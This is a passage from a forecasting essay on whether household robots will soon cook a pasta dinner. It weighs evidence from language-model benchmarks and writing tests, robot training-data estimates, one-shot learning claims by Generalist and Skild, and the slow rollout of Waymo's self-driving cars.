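| Passage | Chose the human | Chose Claude |
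|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction (Cormac McCarthy) | 50% | 50% |
| Fantasy (Ursula K. Le Guin) | 51% | 49% |
| Science writing (Carl Sagan) | 35% | 65% |
| Historical fiction (Hilary Mantel) | 56% | 44% |
| Poetry (Elizabeth Bishop) | 52% | 48% |

These average to 51% for Claude. Without the Sagan passage, Claude's average falls to 48%, so its lead comes from one pair.

A blind test is fairer than a labelled one. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) found that both people and models rate a passage more favourably when a label attributes it to a human. But a blind-test result near 50% can be misleading. *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* (Read) discusses an earlier study in which people identified AI-written poems correctly only 46.6% of the time. Read points out that scoring below chance suggests people could partly tell the two kinds of poem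 apart but were wrong about which kind was AI-written.

Some complaints about style have lasted. *Fabula* (2026) lists repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext and predictable endings among the faults writers found in earlier models, though it says newer ones are improving. According to the post that broke down the Times results, Claude's metaphors often don't make sense and its sentences don't support one another. For example, Claude writes in its fantasy passage that every remedy has a cost, then gives the example of a fever that is brought down but will rise again somewhere else.

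Length matters even more. FlowingData (2026) notes that the Times passages were too short to need sustained coherence. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared human and machine translations of excerpts of about 8,000 words from 15 novels. The 15 readers could not reliably tell which was which, but they significantly preferred the human versions when they read closely.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, found that models still contradict their own facts, characters and rules when they write stories of thousands of words. The contradictions mostly concern facts and timing, and they tend to appear around the middle of the story. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) extends the work to stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words. At that length, the AI judge that counts the contradictions can't list them all when it reads the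 whole story at once, so a low count may only mean that the judge missed some.

In 2020, readers in an OpenAI study could barely distinguish GPT-3's 500-word articles from human ones. People now complain about coherence in texts about a hundred times as long. A forecaster in 2019 should have expected a model to write a coherent page soon, but might still be waiting for a consistent novel. Folding a towel and doing all of a household's laundry differ in a similar way.

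### Benchmarks that rose quickly

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so progress on it is easier to measure than progress in writing prose. Developers call a benchmark *saturated* when scores are so high that it can no longer be used to tell good systems apart. Scores on two difficult benchmarks rose from almost zero to saturation in under a year and a half.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
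|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) | 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025) | 37.5% (November 2025) | 10 months |

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. The 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table of results, so it is weaker evidence than a score the benchmark's organisers had checked.

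FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives both scores in the table and reports that GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reduced the original 50 problems to 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If a problem's official answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit, so the launch score may have been too low. The effect is probably small compared with the rise, because even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a 5% score on the whole set would be about 9% on the sound ones.

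Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic fields, rose more slowly. No model reached 10% when the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched it in January 2025. That November, Google reported a score of 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without web search or other tools. Scores therefore rose about 3 points a month, compared with about 6 on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 over the longer periods in the table. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and newer models have probably scored higher. The exam also tests obscure knowledge, which a model may not be able to work out by reasoning.

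Scores on a benchmark can rise suddenly, partly because its designers choose questions of similar difficulty. If every question is slightly too hard for today's models, a moderate improvement lets them answer most of the questions at about the same time. A score can therefore rise from 5% to 95% without the model becoming 19 times more capable.

### The argument from language models to robots

The case for expecting robots to improve in the same way has three premises:

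1. Language models did many tasks badly but not at zero, and then improved within a few years.
2. The improvement had a general cause, so developers did not have to solve each failure separately.
3. Robots now do many chores badly but not at zero, and a similar cause is improving them.

If all three premises are true, a chore that robots do badly today will probably not stay difficult for long. The third premise needs evidence about robots, which the next section examines. The first two are about language models, and the record supports both to some extent.

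The early models provide good support for the second premise. Marcus himself considered it a strength of GPT-2 that its engineers had to write almost no rules about particular subjects. GPT-3 improved at counting, geography and household problems together, and ChatGPT met five of the survey's milestones at once. These improvements on unrelated tasks came from larger models and more training data.

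But not every fix was general. The excerpts that experts preferred came from models each fine-tuned on one author's books. Alexander gives the hypothetical example of ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked mostly by matching keywords. If a user said hello in the middle of a conversation, ELIZA would greet them as if they had just met. A programmer could easily fix this without making the program much better at anything else. A forecaster should therefore check whether a robot that learns to close one air fryer also gets better at closing other appliances.

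The first premise is more doubtful as a basis for a forecast, because it describes the cases people remember. To get a base rate, a forecaster also has to count the tasks that models continued to do badly.

### How the choice of cases raises the base rate

People who design benchmarks usually choose tasks just beyond what current systems can do. A test on which every system scores zero for ten years is of little use for comparing systems, so few people build one and even fewer keep reporting the results. As a result, benchmarks leave out the hardest tasks. Press coverage adds to this effect, since headlines go to benchmarks that are solved from one release to the next rather than to those on which scores barely change.

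Lists of failures have a different bias. Marcus and Davis designed their prompts to be hard, tried them on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game answered well. They then put the remaining prompts to GPT-3 itself. Their full list of 157 examples contained 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed cases. They warned that these totals don't measure how often GPT-3 succeeds, partly because the list contains near-duplicates. Prompts that have failed once often succeed on another attempt or with slightly different wording, so some items on a list of failures would pass a second test even if nobody had improved the model.

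The 15 prompts in the table also overlap as evidence, because a single improvement in a model can fix many of them together, just as one new grasp can help a robot fold many kinds of shirt. They are closer to two or three pieces of evidence, one for each time a better model arrived.

A list from before anyone knew the results avoids some of these problems. The survey that Alexander discusses used 32 milestones that the organisers had written down by 2016, covering language, games, mathematics and physical tasks. By his account, AI had reached 9 to 11 of them by 2023, since his tables disagree about two. This is a very different record from the other lists:

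| Cases | How people chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 prompts from Marcus and Davis | The current model had just failed | All 15 passed in about three years |
| The three benchmarks above | Well known, and hard for models at launch | Two nearly perfect within 16 months |
| 32 survey milestones | Written down in advance, across many fields | 9 to 11 reached in about seven years |

The survey also shows how much the estimated rate of progress depends on the period chosen. If AI had reached milestones at a constant rate over the seven years, each milestone would have had about a 13% to 17% chance of being reached in any three-year period. But AI had reached only one by the end of 2020, and it then reached 8 to 10 of the remaining 31 (26% to 32%) from 2021 to 2023.

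The higher rate is probably the better guide to the next three years, because developers now have more money and better methods than in 2016, and AI has certainly reached more of the milestones since Alexander's count. The survey also has limits, because its organisers chose some milestones that were far out of reach, and its list mixes tasks that AI did badly with tasks it had never attempted. Still, when a forecaster knows only that AI can't do a task yet, the survey suggests starting from about 30%, not the near-certainty that the lists of failures imply.

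### Scores that rose for the wrong reasons

Some of the apparent progress came from flaws in the benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real problems in software projects and checks each fix automatically. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a good measure of coding ability (discussed in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

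Leaked answers raise a model's score, and tests that reject correct work lower it. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the tests for those problems each accepted only one particular solution, a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. A score far above that could mean that the model remembered the solutions, so the last gains on a benchmark can be the least trustworthy.

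However, leaks don't explain most of the earlier progress. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for overlaps with the benchmarks used to test it, after a bug had left some overlaps in. In a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the examples had a possible overlap. When OpenAI removed the examples with possible overlaps and scored GPT-3 again, most results hardly changed. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell by 3 percentage points. OpenAI suspected that the remaining questions were simply harder, because a much smaller model showed a similar drop.

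A physical test is harder to leak, because a robot still has to do the task, such as picking up a pot. But training a robot on the objects used in the test, as Physical Intelligence seems to have done with its locks, can mislead forecasters much as a leaked benchmark does.

### A low score and a rising score

A score near zero does not show whether progress has started. On the original 50 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, 5% means two or three correct answers, so one lucky answer would raise the score by two percentage points. A forecaster who saw only that score, or only the 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, could not have known that scores on both benchmarks would pass 90% by autumn 2026.

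Forecasts based on low scores on the first version of ARC-AGI could have been badly wrong in either direction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and that OpenAI's o3 then reached 75.7% that December. A forecaster who expected rapid progress in 2020 would have waited four years for it, and one who decided in early 2024 that the benchmark was beyond language models would have been wrong within the year. The jump came from a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering, and it was hard to predict from four years of nearly flat scores.

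A forecaster with at least two scores from the same test can see whether systems are improving. A rise from 20% to 40% on an unchanged test is better evidence than a single score of 40%, and it is better still if several developers report similar gains. Even then, progress may slow before scores reach a useful level, since rare errors take the longest to fix.

For long tasks, the score for the whole task can hide progress on the steps. In the earlier example of a 20-step dinner, a robot that can't retry completes about 1% of dinners if it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, 12% at 90% and 82% at 99%. The robot can get much better at the steps while still completing almost no dinners, and then appear to improve suddenly. For a chore like cooking, forecasters should therefore look for repeated measurements of both the steps and the finished meal.

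For laundry, such figures exist for some garments, but the companies usually change the items or the robot between reports. The pasta dinner doesn't have even a first score, because no developer appears to have tried it repeatedly in unfamiliar kitchens and published the results. The partial success with the air fryer suggests that robots can sometimes complete some of the steps, but it doesn't show how quickly their chance of success is rising. People are optimistic about the language-model record because scores rose quickly.

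## Whether the language-model record applies to robots

People automated the easiest mental tasks one at a time. Engineers wrote out the steps of arithmetic and built special programs to play chess. Models later learned to write essays, converse and code at almost the same time, after developers trained them on a very broad range of text. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, expects the automation of physical work to follow the same pattern. Specialised machines have been taking over single physical tasks since the 1700s. Self-driving cars handle far more variety than factory robots, but they can only drive. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots with similarly broad training will do much of the remaining work, such as mining and machine repair.

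*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy Lee, who writes for Understanding AI, about when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. This is a much harder milestone than making dinner. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Many of Lee's reasons concern repairs, costs and the time it takes to build hundreds of millions of robots. These matter little for the pasta question, where one expensive robot would be enough. Lee also thinks robot hands are far worse than human ones, which would matter for cooking too. Cotra suspects control is a bigger obstacle than the hands themselves.

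Her argument holds for household chores only if developers can find enough data and robots keep improving as the data grows. Training on some tasks also has to help with others, or developers will have to teach robots every chore separately.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Language-model developers didn't have to produce most of their training data, because people had already written it and put it online. Nobody had recorded hand movements on that scale. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that go into a large model. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings.

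Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who doubts that today's robots can clean a house, cites a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the 100,000-year figure. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years. That is about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. An essay on Patel's website, *the sample efficiency black hole*, puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so 100,000 years may now be too low.

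Teleoperation closes the data gap slowly. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg points out that steering a robot for eight hours produces only eight hours of data. Even 1,000 robots recording without a break would need a century to close the gap. Goldberg does not expect humanoid butlers within ten years.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the unit. Goldberg compares hours of reading with hours of robot operation, although a robot's cameras and motors produce far more data in an hour than a reader takes in. Levine compared datasets instead and found a gap of only 10 to 100 times. His measure can overstate the amount of useful robot data. He told Patel that each moment of a robot recording is much like the one before, so a large file may contain little that is new. Text is also more concentrated, because people write down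 what matters to them, while a camera records everything in view.

Both comparisons also leave open how much data robots need. Levine tentatively guesses that they need as much experience as language models. People learn from far less. According to the essay on Patel's website, a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood and can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of recordings, yet robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. A better way of learning could therefore shrink the gap without new data, but a forecaster can't assume that somebody will find one by 2029.

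Better methods have already greatly reduced the data robots need to learn simple tasks. Fox News describes a study in Science Robotics in which researchers taught a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks with less than 24 hours of human demonstrations, or under a minute and a half per task on average. Their system splits each task into two steps, lining up with the object and then handling it, and reuses what it learned from earlier tasks.

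### Where more data could come from

Developers have collected much more data since Goldberg's estimate. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, gathered over 100,000 hours of robot data in less than a year. Generalist has recorded people instead of robots, collecting over 500,000 hours of human movement according to Machine Heart's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning*. The table converts these figures into years of continuous recording. The table's first figure comes from *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on the robotics blog It Can Think.

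| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence's robot recordings for its first model | 10,000 | 1 |
| Scale AI's robot recordings | Over 100,000 | Over 11 |
| Ambi Robotics' package-handling robots | About 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist's recordings of people | Over 500,000 | Over 57 |
| Goldberg's estimate for text and images | About 880 million | 100,000 |

Even Generalist's collection would have to be about 1,750 times larger to reach Goldberg's target. The rows also differ in data quality, since a household robot would probably learn more from half a million hours of people working in many places than from the same number of hours in one warehouse.

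Goldberg prefers to solve this by collecting data from robots that already earn money. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered its 22 years of data over four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people help out. Ambi got them working well enough to sell by combining machine learning with conventional engineering, such as calculating how an arm should move. It then used the data to improve the sorting and to teach robots to stack packages, a related skill.

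Levine also wants robots to learn while they work. He told Patel that it is more useful to ask how much data a company needs to start this cycle than how much it needs to finish. The cycle could become fast if home robots sell. If 10,000 robots, about as many as 1X says it sold in five days, each recorded 12 hours of varied work a day, they would produce 5,000 years of data every year and reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in two decades. A fleet ten times as large would need two years. But people have to buy the robots first, and early models will mostly do simple chores, often with a person in control. Data from those chores would help less with cooking, especially since 1X plans to block cooking at first.

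Goldberg says YouTube holds about 35,000 years of human video, including many people cooking and folding laundry. It is hard to recover the exact movement of each finger in three dimensions from a flat picture. Levine sees a further problem, that a learner needs to know what to look for. Someone who spends a year watching recordings of every sport will learn little about how to play tennis, he says, but someone who knows they will have to play it can study the right things. For the same reason, he expects a model that has already learned to control a robot to get more out of video.

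Cameras and sensors that people wear while they work give cleaner data, but the recorded hand positions still have gaps. *Learning from Incomplete Actions* (2026) measured these gaps in 1,249 recordings of people folding towels, stacking blocks and doing similar tasks. Most lasted half a second or less. Gaps of more than a second, long enough for a person to grasp and release a towel, made up only about 10% of the gaps but 44% of the missing time. The researchers left out their recordings of plate-wiping because the estimated hand positions were too unreliable.

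Generalist avoids part of this problem by having people work with a pair of handheld grippers, so that the recorded movements resemble a robot's. Figure is relying on the amount of video it collects. At its claimed rate of about 50,000 hours a day, it would need about 48 years to collect 100,000 years' worth. If the rate doubled every year, it would need about five.

The blog It Can Think combines all these sources in a more optimistic estimate. It starts with the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, a 2023 language model. A robot that records ten images a second, each counted as one token, would need about 6,300 years to produce that many. The blog multiplies this by ten because robots stand idle and much of their data is useless, then rounds up to 70,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots reduces that to 70 years. The blog then adds ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for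 every year of robot data, and arrives at 0.7 years for a project costing about a billion dollars.

The last step underestimates the time needed because the blog divides by ten twice, but one year of robot data, ten of simulation and ten of video add up to 21 years, not 100. Dividing 70 years by 21 gives 3.3 years. For 20 trillion tokens, which is closer to what language models use now, the same fleet would need 33 years. Ten times as many robots would bring this back to 3.3 years, so a rich company could plausibly collect that much data by the early 2030s. The blog warns that this estimate fails if robots need real data about contact between a gripper and an object, which neither simulation nor video supplies.

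### What more data has done so far

Roboticists disagree on whether data will be enough to solve robotics. At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six of them formally debated the claim that "data will solve robotics and automation", according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Researchers can settle part of the disagreement by training the same kind of model on different amounts of data.

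The most careful comparison is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, which measures what a robot gains from training on many tasks before it learns a new one. The researchers pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of recordings, which included public data and more than 500 tasks of their own. They then fine-tuned the models on single tasks and compared each with a policy trained on that task alone. The comparison used 1,800 blind trials on real robots and about 47,000 in simulation.

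Pretrained policies needed much less data to learn new tasks. The policy without pretraining never finished setting a breakfast table, and a pretrained policy got further through that task with only 15% of the training examples. Across five long tasks in simulation, pretrained policies needed less than 30% of the data to do as well as policies without pretraining.

It also made the robots less sensitive to changes in their conditions. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining, the fine-tuned policies were clearly better than the single-task ones on three under normal conditions, and on ten when the researchers changed the conditions. This is encouraging for the pasta question, because conditions differ from kitchen to kitchen.

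The researchers also pretrained on different amounts of data: a quarter of their own tasks, half, all of them, and all of them plus the public data. Each increase helped when they had only 15% of the examples for a new task, but less pretraining might have been enough when they had plenty. They tested this only in simulation, and they measured how far the robot got through a task because it finished too rarely for success rates to distinguish the models.

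The results on real robots were also mixed. On five difficult new tasks, including coring an apple and fitting a bicycle part, pretrained policies made clearly more progress on four but had a clearly higher success rate on only two. Fine-tuning could also go wrong. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the robot stayed in its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts.

Generalist reports much larger gains from much more data. It presented its GEN-0 model in November 2025 as evidence that robots improve predictably with more data and computing power, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). GEN-1 followed in April 2026. Machine Heart reports that the average success rate rose from 64% with GEN-0 to 99% with GEN-1.

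It is unclear how much of that rise came from data. *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) lists several other changes that could have raised the success rate, including practice by reinforcement learning, more human guidance and new techniques for running the model. The stronger evidence is that Generalist trained the underlying model only on recordings of people, with no robot data. If that works as well as the company claims, the amount of teleoperation matters much less than Goldberg assumed.

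Skild AI's *Introducing S1* reports a controlled study that comes closer to isolating the effect of data. The company trained models on between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of recordings, giving some models each task as a written instruction and others a video of somebody doing it. On tasks absent from the training data, the models given written instructions improved slowly and reached only 9% at 100,000 hours, while those given videos reached 66%.

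So a hundred times more data did little to improve the robot's performance on new tasks when it received only written instructions. But the 9% comes from a model Skild built for comparison, and other companies may do better with written instructions. Physical Intelligence reports 60% to 80% on tasks new to π0.7, although it used different tasks and gave the robot more detailed prompts.

Skild also concedes that a policy with no pretraining can match the best performance of a pretrained one if it has enough recordings of the task, which means tens to hundreds of hours for moderately complex tasks. This fits Toyota's finding that pretraining helps most when examples are scarce. Broad training seems to reduce the number of recordings needed to teach a robot a new chore, but there is less evidence that it makes the robot more reliable at a chore it has already practised extensively.

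The same distinction came up when Patel asked Levine why Physical Intelligence didn't hire 100 times as many people to steer robots. Levine replied that more of the same data would take a robot from ten tasks to 100. Making it fast, robust and able to handle rare problems requires different data, and the company did not yet know which. Language-model developers had an easier choice, because they could start by training on most of the text they could find.

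### Learning from one example

Patel also argued that robot models should have fewer unexpected abilities than language models. Language models have abilities that nobody planned because the web contains examples of almost everything, whereas robot companies choose what to record. Levine answered that new abilities also come from combining old ones. A language model can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet that dictionaries use, although it has probably never seen one written that way. His company's laundry robot once picked up two T-shirts by accident and threw the second back into the bin, which nobody had told it to do.

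Two companies claimed in August 2026 that their robots could learn a new task from a single example. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The developer adds the example to the model's input, next to the current camera image, and the model uses both to choose the robot's actions without being retrained. GPT-3 had a similar ability with text in 2020.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip, unscrewing a jar and taking money out of a wallet. After one example lasting 3 to 12 seconds, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. After brief fine-tuning on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 examples, it succeeded 83% of the time. Generalist says it never trained the model to learn from a single example and that the ability emerged after months of pretraining.

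Skild's tasks are much longer. Its robot potted a plant, cooked a pancake, made filter coffee and assembled a kit, in runs of up to ten minutes. For the plant, an employee recorded an example in six minutes, and the robot started work five minutes later. Skild estimates that one such example is as useful as about 380 examples used for fine-tuning, although fine-tuning on 2,000 examples still gave a better result, at 86%.

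Skild's 66% is an average success rate per step, and people helped the robot past each failure so that they could score the remaining steps. If each step had an independent 66% chance of success and nobody helped, the robot would complete a ten-step task less than 2% of the time. Even at 86% per step, it would complete only about 22%. Generalist's 59% is for whole tasks, but those tasks take seconds, so neither result is close to showing that a robot can make dinner without help.

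It is also hard to tell how new the tasks were to the models. Generalist says it did not deliberately add them to the training data, but it chose them without regard to what the data contained. The company describes the effect as closer to reminding the model of something it almost knows. Skild says its four long tasks were absent from its data, and argues that other companies' examples are mostly short or already familiar to the model. But a task can be new as a whole and still consist of familiar steps. Flipping a pancake is a better test than pouring water, because Skild's model had not trained on the flipping movement.

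Neither Generalist nor Skild offered outside confirmation when it announced its results. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the results lack independent validation. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* points out that Skild published no technical report, number of trials or margin of error, and used a benchmark it has not released. Both companies sell robot models, and Skild has raised nearly $1.7 billion, according to The Robot Report.

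An independent test would be fairly easy to run. Outsiders could bring ten unfamiliar chores and their own objects, record one example of each chore, and count how often the robot finished without help. If teaching a task takes 11 minutes, as Skild says, repeating the trials would take most of the time. A success rate of even 30% on whole tasks lasting several minutes would be strong evidence that skills transfer.

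Commercial robots do not yet work this way. Understanding AI reported from a pharmaceutical warehouse in China where a Galbot robot took boxes off shelves. The company had to train it on each new product, though this took only five minutes. Understanding AI also notes that companies that make humanoid robots generally look for jobs that vary too much for conventional machines but not too much for current AI. Home cooking varies more than almost any of these jobs.

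Learning from one example matters mainly because that variety requires so much data. Holson's rule of thumb is that each step towards working more generally takes about ten times as much data. Two steps would therefore take 900 hours of recordings if the starting point is nine hours, but a little over eight hours if it is Generalist's five minutes. The comparison is optimistic, because opening a zip is easier than washing a pan. But if learning from a few examples also works for longer chores, developers could collect enough data to teach a robot hundreds of them.

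Generalist compares its result to GPT-3, which averaged about 45% across many language tasks after one example. GPT-4 followed almost three years later. If robots kept to the same schedule, they would reach the equivalent of GPT-4 in mid-2029, a few months before the deadline for the pasta question. The weak point in this comparison is that OpenAI could use existing text, while robot companies still have to record most of their training data.

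### Why dancing came before folding

Robots learned to do backflips before they could reliably fold a shirt, although people find backflips much harder. Brian Machado, the chief executive of the robotics company Bracket Bot, explained the difference to Understanding AI by saying that "the floor doesn't do anything." A robot doing a backflip has to predict how its own body will move, but a robot folding a shirt also has to predict how the shirt will move.

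This makes a large difference in simulation. To teach a robot a dance, a developer can build a virtual copy of the robot from known measurements, such as the length and weight of each limb and the strength of each motor, and put it on a flat floor. The copy then practises the routine by reinforcement learning, and a program scores each attempt on whether the robot followed the choreography and stayed on its feet. Many copies can practise at once. Developers can generate the missing data for this kind of task on a computer, so Goldberg's gap hardly matters.

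Manipulation is much harder to simulate because small errors have large effects. When a gripper picks up a glass, the result depends on where the gripper's edges touch, how far the rubber on its fingers bends and how rough the surface is microscopically. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop the glass. A robot can therefore learn a grasp in a realistic-looking simulation that fails on a real table. Cloth is even harder to simulate because every touch changes its shape. Food also changes as it cooks, so a simulation of frying an egg would have to capture how the white sets and sticks to the pan.

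Skild's models arrived in the same order, with walking before manipulation. In 2025 it released a walking model that could use its recent experience to adapt to an unfamiliar robot body. A comparable model for manipulation followed a year later. One company's release dates are weak evidence, but Skild took the same general approach to both problems and had many of the same reasons to work on them.

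Simulation may become more useful for manipulation as models improve. Generalist recorded an example in a simulator and used it to show a real robot what to do, though the robot's model had not trained on any simulated data. The simulator only had to convey the task, because the robot relied on what it had learned from recordings of real objects. Levine likewise thinks robot models will get more out of simulation once they have learned enough from the real world, just as pilots benefit from a flight simulator because they know it stands in for a real aircraft. He adds that practice in a model's own simulation can't teach it new facts about the world, so people still have to supply real data on, for example, how a wet noodle slides off a fork.

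The progress in dancing is therefore weak evidence about folding and cooking. That progress is also limited to some kinds of dancing. A robot that dances with a person has to respond to a partner who pulls, hesitates and steps in the wrong place, and a simulator would need a realistic model of that partner. Improvising alone to unfamiliar music is easier because, although the robot has to choose its movements as it goes, the floor does not move.

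## Self-driving cars and the wait between prototype and product

Forecasters who doubt that robots will soon cook dinner often compare household robots to self-driving cars. In the mid-2010s, dozens of startups began working on self-driving cars and quickly had them driving themselves in tests. Many people wrongly concluded that driverless cars would be common within a few years. If household robots are at the same stage now, the first good video of a robot making pasta could come more than a decade before anyone can buy the robot.

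### The promises of 2015 and 2016

Understanding AI collected several forecasts about self-driving cars that did not come true. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving project, said that his eldest son was 11 and would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. In 2016 Ford said it planned to mass-produce a car with no steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years, and said that by 2025 owning a car would "go the way of the DVD".

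Google's project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, about a year after Urmson's date and only in part of the Phoenix area. Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the developer they had both backed, in 2022. Lyft now offers driverless rides in Nashville, but in Waymo's cars. A driverless taxi therefore existed fairly soon after Urmson's date, but the forecasts were much further off about how many people could use one.

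Waymo now provides more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week in 15 US cities (InsideEVs, *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*), up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* noted that weekly rides had grown from 10,000 to 250,000 in about two years and suggested they could reach a million by early 2026. But late in 2026, the published figure was still about half that.

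Waymo's safety record is very good. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, while its cars were in about three. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These are Waymo's own calculations, but it has to report its crashes to federal regulators, and Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review. Analysts cited by Quartz caution that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

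The human figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo has had the most trouble recently. Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025 and paused them in May 2026 to work on how its cars handle construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis over the same problem (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). After these fixes, three of its cars still drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere else too, though it had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after*).

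### Why the last stretch takes so long

In a debate with Cotra, Lee recalls that Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. It proved very hard to predict when the software would reach 99.99%, though people had thought they could extrapolate to that date.

In 10,000 cases, a 99% success rate means 100 failures and a 99.99% success rate means one. To get from 99% to 99.99%, a developer has to eliminate 99 of every 100 failures. Rarer failures also take longer to show up. The table shows this for a household robot that does 50 chores a day.

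| Success rate | How often the robot fails | Failures in a year | Time without a failure needed to show this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Five times a day | About 1,800 | Under a day |
| 99% | Every two days | About 180 | 6 days |
| 99.9% | Every 20 days | About 18 | 60 days |
| 99.99% | Every 200 days | About 2 | 600 days |

The last column uses the rule of three. A developer who wants to be 95% confident of a success rate of at least 99.99% needs about 30,000 chores in a row without a failure, or a longer test if the robot fails even once.

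Finding the causes also takes a long time. Suppose half of the robot's failures have one cause, a quarter have another, an eighth have a third, and so on. A developer that starts at 99% reliability and fixes the most common causes first has to fix seven of them to get past 99.99%. On average, a single robot fails from the first cause every four days, but from the seventh only about once every 256 days. The developer may need to see that failure several times to understand what went wrong.

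With 1,000 robots in use, the seventh cause appears about four times a day. This gives companies a strong reason to put many robots into homes early, but their first customers then have to put up with frequent failures. A larger fleet also runs into more kinds of problems. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that were flashing their red lights. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets. Other Waymo cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco.

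A developer can therefore improve its machines and still see more failures. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, although its crash rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Some failures appear only as machines age. After working for some time without trouble, a few humanoids made by Agility Robotics began to fall over when they crouched. When they stood up again, the faulty leg worked normally. The company eventually found that a circuit board in the leg had been slowly bending, until crouching pulled a cable loose. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, according to Understanding AI, so a test of 50 attempts on a new robot could not have found it.

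For cars, the failures that matter most are extremely rare. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 4.8 million miles. Even with no such crashes, a company's cars would need to drive about 14 million miles to show, at 95% confidence, that they were safer than the benchmark. Waymo's researchers published an early comparison at 7.1 million miles. Cars only as safe as the benchmark would have had about a 22% chance of driving that far without a serious-injury crash.

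### Brooks's ten-year rule

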